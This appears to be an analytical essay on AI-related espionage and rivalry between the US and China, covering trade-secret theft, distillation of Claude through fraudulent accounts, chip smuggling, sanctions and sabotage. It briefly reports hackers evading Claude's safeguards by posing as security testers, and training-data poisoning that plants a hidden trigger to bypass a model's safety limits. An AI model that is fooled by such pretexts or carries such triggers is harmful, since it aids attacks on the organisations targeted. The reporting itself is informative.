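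While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up called Rongshu, and in 2023 he founded another, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he told potential investors his company had experience with Google's system and would "just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting the company, an intern used his identification card to make him appear to be at the office.

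In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Ding had applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government, but only at the end of 2023, months after the uploads had stopped.

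The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in the August ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. But at the sentencing on 1 September, he called it systematic and brazen. He sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, but a court in Seoul gave seven years to the former Samsung manager who passed secrets to CXMT. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges.

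Mahmood wrote, before the judge's ruling, that Ding had worked with Chinese intelligence officers. The part of the verdict that still stands doesn't support that. On the present record, Ding hoped to get rich in China from his employer's secrets. The Chinese government rewards people who bring such secrets home, so it can benefit from a theft like this without ordering it.

How much China gained is also unclear. The files Ding took explain how to get the most out of a large number of chips, which is useful to a country short of compute. But a design for a Google chip is of limited use without a factory that can make it, and prosecutors did not have to prove that anyone had used the files. The case also does not support the idea that export controls cause theft, because Ding started uploading files in May 2022, five months before the United States introduced its main controls on AI chips.

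Know-how can also leak without theft. In September 2026 MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, warned that a Chinese research institute had been paying for AI research at British universities and passing the results to China's main spy agency. Mint's *Behind the Nvidia affair sits a vast Chinese spying machine* reports that more than 100 academics may have helped without knowing it. China worries about losing know-how too. Mahmood cites a report that the government made researchers at DeepSeek hand in their passports.

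### Millions of questions to Claude

Distillation accounts for most of what Chinese companies are known to have taken, though "taken" may not be the right word. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so the companies needed accounts that hid who they were.

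CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports that the companies reached Claude through middlemen who spread the questions over large networks of accounts. When Anthropic closed one account, another replaced it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting answers, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

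Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimates that the exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. The last column of the table divides his estimate among the three companies, assuming their exchanges were equally long on average.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1 to 4 billion |
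| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 31 to 82 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 118 to 314 billion |

CNAS compares these amounts with the 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek is thought to have used to fine-tune R1, the model that made it famous in January 2025. A third of the total would be about 8 to 21 times as large, rather than the "orders of magnitude" larger that CNAS claims. But the three companies didn't take equal shares, and DeepSeek's would be smaller than the R1 dataset. The evidence of large-scale copying is therefore strong against MiniMax and Moonshot but much weaker against DeepSeek, though DeepSeek may have had other accounts that Anthropic missed.

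A small number of exchanges can still be valuable. Anthropic said DeepSeek had used Claude partly to grade its own model's answers, and the model then learned from the grades. Grading takes fewer tokens than copying whole answers and is especially useful for tasks such as rewriting a large program, where only a capable model can judge whether the result is right.

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's figures, and the company has a commercial interest in restricting its Chinese competitors. But OpenAI has made similar accusations, and Google, without naming anyone, has described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts. In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused several companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on a large scale. They also described a grey market of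 resellers, called "transfer stations", that helps Chinese customers get around restrictions. The agencies may have relied partly on information from the American companies, so their advisory may not be fully independent evidence.

### What the copying was worth, and who ordered it

The three agencies called distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop models. CNAS is more cautious about its effect. Measuring that effect directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the American answers and once without, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that only the Chinese companies have.

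CNAS argues that competent companies in a cutthroat market would not go to so much trouble if distillation didn't work. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that distillation helped them much. At half a cent per thousand tokens, the low price used in the previous section, all the answers in Lambert's estimate would have cost $750,000 to $2 million. At 20 times that price, they would have cost $15 million to $40 million. Companies spending far more than that on chips might well pay that much for a modest improvement.

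Comparing American and Chinese models doesn't reveal much about how much Chinese developers copied either. CNAS notes that Chinese models do best on programming and science, and worse on abstract puzzles. Their developers may have copied the skills that are easiest to copy, or concentrated on skills that customers pay for. Mahmood thinks Chinese models stay a few months behind because it takes that long to distil each new American model. But a company that read about new techniques and reproduced them would also stay a few months behind.

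Some of the better evidence comes from China. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, as saying that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". It adds that a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm in an interview that the practice was widespread.

The Chinese government says distillation is common practice and the charges are groundless. The technique is common. American companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and OpenAI sells customers tools for it, but the models' owners permit these uses. Anthropic complained about fraudulent accounts and broken terms of use, which a general defence of distillation doesn't address.

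Nobody has shown publicly that Beijing directed the campaigns. CNAS says they may have been coordinated, because the three companies used similar methods, but buying access from the same resellers would also make their methods look similar. The Chinese military has used DeepSeek's models, so the state benefits from what the companies build. In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House science office blamed "foreign entities, principally based in China", but did not say that the Chinese government was behind them.

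Distillation is weak evidence about what states would do in a race, because the companies had an obvious commercial motive and were not choosing between copying Claude and bombing a data centre.

### Smuggled chips and the Nvidia affair

Smugglers supply some of the hardware that hackers can't steal. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. In March 2026 they charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders, over servers worth about $2.5 billion that had allegedly been sold for diversion to China.

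At roughly $30,000 per chip, $160 million would buy about 5,000. Chinese firms have legally bought more than a million weaker Nvidia graphics cards this year. Smuggling matters more if the Super Micro allegations are true, but even then it is one of several ways round the export controls, along with legal purchases and rented data centres.

American investigators suspect Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of sending restricted Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies this.

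Nvidia's board opened an inquiry into whether its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been targeted by a foreign intelligence effort, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia investigates whether CEO Jensen Huang was targeted by Chinese spy* (2026). The board said it had no reason to think that national security had suffered. Nigel Inkster, a former director of operations at MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, told Mint that nobody had offered solid evidence either way on whether Alice Huang was an agent. He also thought that Chinese intelligence would have wanted to get close to Jensen Huang because of his influence over American policy on chip exports. If that was the aim, the effort was an attempt to keep buying chips and had little to do with stealing technology.

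### Sanctions, prosecutions and talks

The American government has responded with legal and economic measures. It promised in the April memorandum to help companies defend themselves and to hold the foreign entities accountable. The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish those who extract the abilities of American models without permission.

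After the September advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and trade blacklisting would be "on the table" when covert distillation crossed the line into intellectual property theft. His wording doesn't define that line, and the question is unsettled in American law. Xi Jinping's 2015 promise doesn't clearly cover covert distillation, because it was about hacking and these companies had used accounts.

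The Chinese embassy called the distillation accusations a deliberate attack on China's progress, and a foreign ministry spokeswoman said the two countries should strengthen cooperation. Trump hosted Xi in Washington later that month as planned, and the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI. Evidently neither side thought the accusations were serious enough to call off the meeting.

On 19 October the State Department did impose sanctions, but over Ding's theft. It listed Zhisuan, the investment firm MiraclePlus and three of MiraclePlus's affiliates under a 2023 law on the theft of trade secrets. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or debt, according to VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The State Department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan its first funding in return for a stake. MiraclePlus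 denies investing and is trying to get the sanctions lifted, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the sanctions egregious and promised "necessary measures" without saying what they would be. China refines most of the world's rare earths, so it could do real damage. But the sanctions target only five small entities, and a ban on American investment is a mild punishment for stealing the plans of an AI supercomputer.

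The responses resemble those in the older cases of industrial espionage. Washington has also eased some limits on chip sales during the same period, which it would be very unlikely to do if it saw Chinese copying as a threat to national survival.

### American models in the hands of Chinese hackers

A state can also use a rival's AI without stealing it. In September 2025 hackers used Claude to attack about 30 companies and government bodies. Anthropic said it was confident that the Chinese state was behind the attacks. It also said that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work. The hackers got past Claude's restrictions by pretending to be security testers working for the targets. As many as four of the attacks succeeded, according to Mint's *Chinese hackers used Anthropic’s AI to automate cyberattacks*.

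Anthropic noticed and closed the accounts. It could not have done that if the hackers had been running their own copy of the model, so for this use stolen weights would clearly be better than a subscription. Open-weight models have the same advantage, but in 2025 the hackers evidently thought Claude was worth the risk of getting caught.

Later attacks on the American government have been harder to attribute. In November 2026 the New York Times reported that hackers had got into an unclassified system used by the CIA and two other intelligence agencies. They had used Artex, an AI tool that a Chinese engineer released in July to help organisations defend themselves. According to Mint's *US spy agencies hit by cybersecurity breach*, some early signs pointed to China, but nobody had established who was responsible. Hackers around the world have used Artex, so its origin proves little. On 4 December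 the newspaper reported that hackers linked to China had been using AI against American agencies, but that report remains unverified.

These attacks used AI, but nobody has said that the hackers were after AI technology. Similar tools could help a state steal AI models, and the hackers need not be professionals. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, describes another group that used Claude to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Two of its members were undergraduates at a university in Hunan.

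China's leaders have similar fears about American models. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He warned that some countries could now find and exploit flaws quickly and in large numbers, putting China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He did not claim that anyone had used either model against China.

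Chen's article is a rare description by a senior Chinese official of the danger of being behind in AI. The first risk he listed was to political and ideological security, because hostile forces could use AI to spread rumours and stir up confrontation. He also criticised American export controls and closed models, and said that AI should be an "international public good". These worries are closer to subversion, the main danger that Fearon thinks would remain between nuclear powers, than to a fear that AI will let one country disarm another. A government with such worries has reason to want the models for its own defence, but much less reason to start a war over them. However, the article was meant for publication and may not reveal what Chinese leaders say to each other.

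### Whether anyone has sabotaged a rival's AI

Mahmood's brief treats Chinese sabotage of American AI mostly as something that may happen soon. It describes methods such as deleting partly trained models, putting bugs in training code, taking data centres offline and poisoning, which means planting text in training data to change how the model behaves.

In 2025 a Western researcher, working alone and at almost no cost, poisoned a Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1. He put text on the internet that he guessed AI companies would train on, and once R1 had been trained on it, he could use a hidden trigger to get past the model's safety restrictions. In a separate experiment, researchers found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to poison a model with 13 billion weights, and that larger models did not seem to need more. If one person can hide a trigger in a model for fun, a state could do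 it too, though ruining a model is much harder.

The absence of public cases is weaker evidence that no sabotage has happened than that no bombing has, because engineers might mistake sabotage for their own error, whereas nobody could overlook a bombing.

Someone may have tried to slow American AI down with propaganda. According to Mint, the social network X found 200,000 accounts run by a Chinese bot farm, some of which told Americans that AI data centres had driven up their electricity bills. If the Chinese government was behind this, it was trying to hold its rival back by a very mild method. Many Americans complain about their electricity bills anyway, so the accounts' effect is hard to judge.

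Preparations for more serious attacks are better documented. American officials have warned for years that Chinese hackers are planting malware in critical infrastructure and could set it off in a conflict. In October 2026 the FBI said it had seized tools that hackers linked to the Chinese state had used against targets including an American power company. Hackers could also use access to the power grid to stop AI training. None of this is specific to AI, and China would want such access for a war over Taiwan anyway. But the Chinese government is accused of stealing technology and preparing for sabotage at the same time, so it doesn't seem to treat them as alternatives.

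### The drone strikes in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, a day after the American-led operations against Iran began, drones struck Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. Amazon said that drones had directly hit two in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third, in Bahrain. Banks and other customers lost service.

The strikes were part of a much wider war, in which Iran also fired at military bases, airports and energy facilities across the region. The Iranian news agency Fars linked the attack in Bahrain to data centres' support for the enemy's military and intelligence work. In April Iran's armed forces threatened that if the United States attacked Iranian power plants, they would destroy Stargate, the giant AI campus that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abu Dhabi. They were trying to deter an attack by threatening an expensive American asset, and slowing down American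 AI would have been a side effect.

Iran is also far too weak in AI to be the lagging state in this kind of race. A copy of Claude would not have stopped the bombing, so the strikes can't show whether theft replaces force. Mahmood claims that the Iranians used weapons with Chinese AI built on stolen American technology against American forces that April. If that is true, copied technology was used in a war against the country it came from. But his claim depends on how much the Chinese models drew on American ones, which nobody has been able to measure.

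The strikes do make one of the strategists' assumptions more plausible. Fairly cheap drones disabled large commercial data centres, and the attacker did not need to find a secret site or defeat a nuclear power's defences at home. As American companies build more data centres in the Gulf, a rival could hit some of them without attacking American soil, and might expect a weaker response. It would gain little at present, because most American AI compute is still in the United States.
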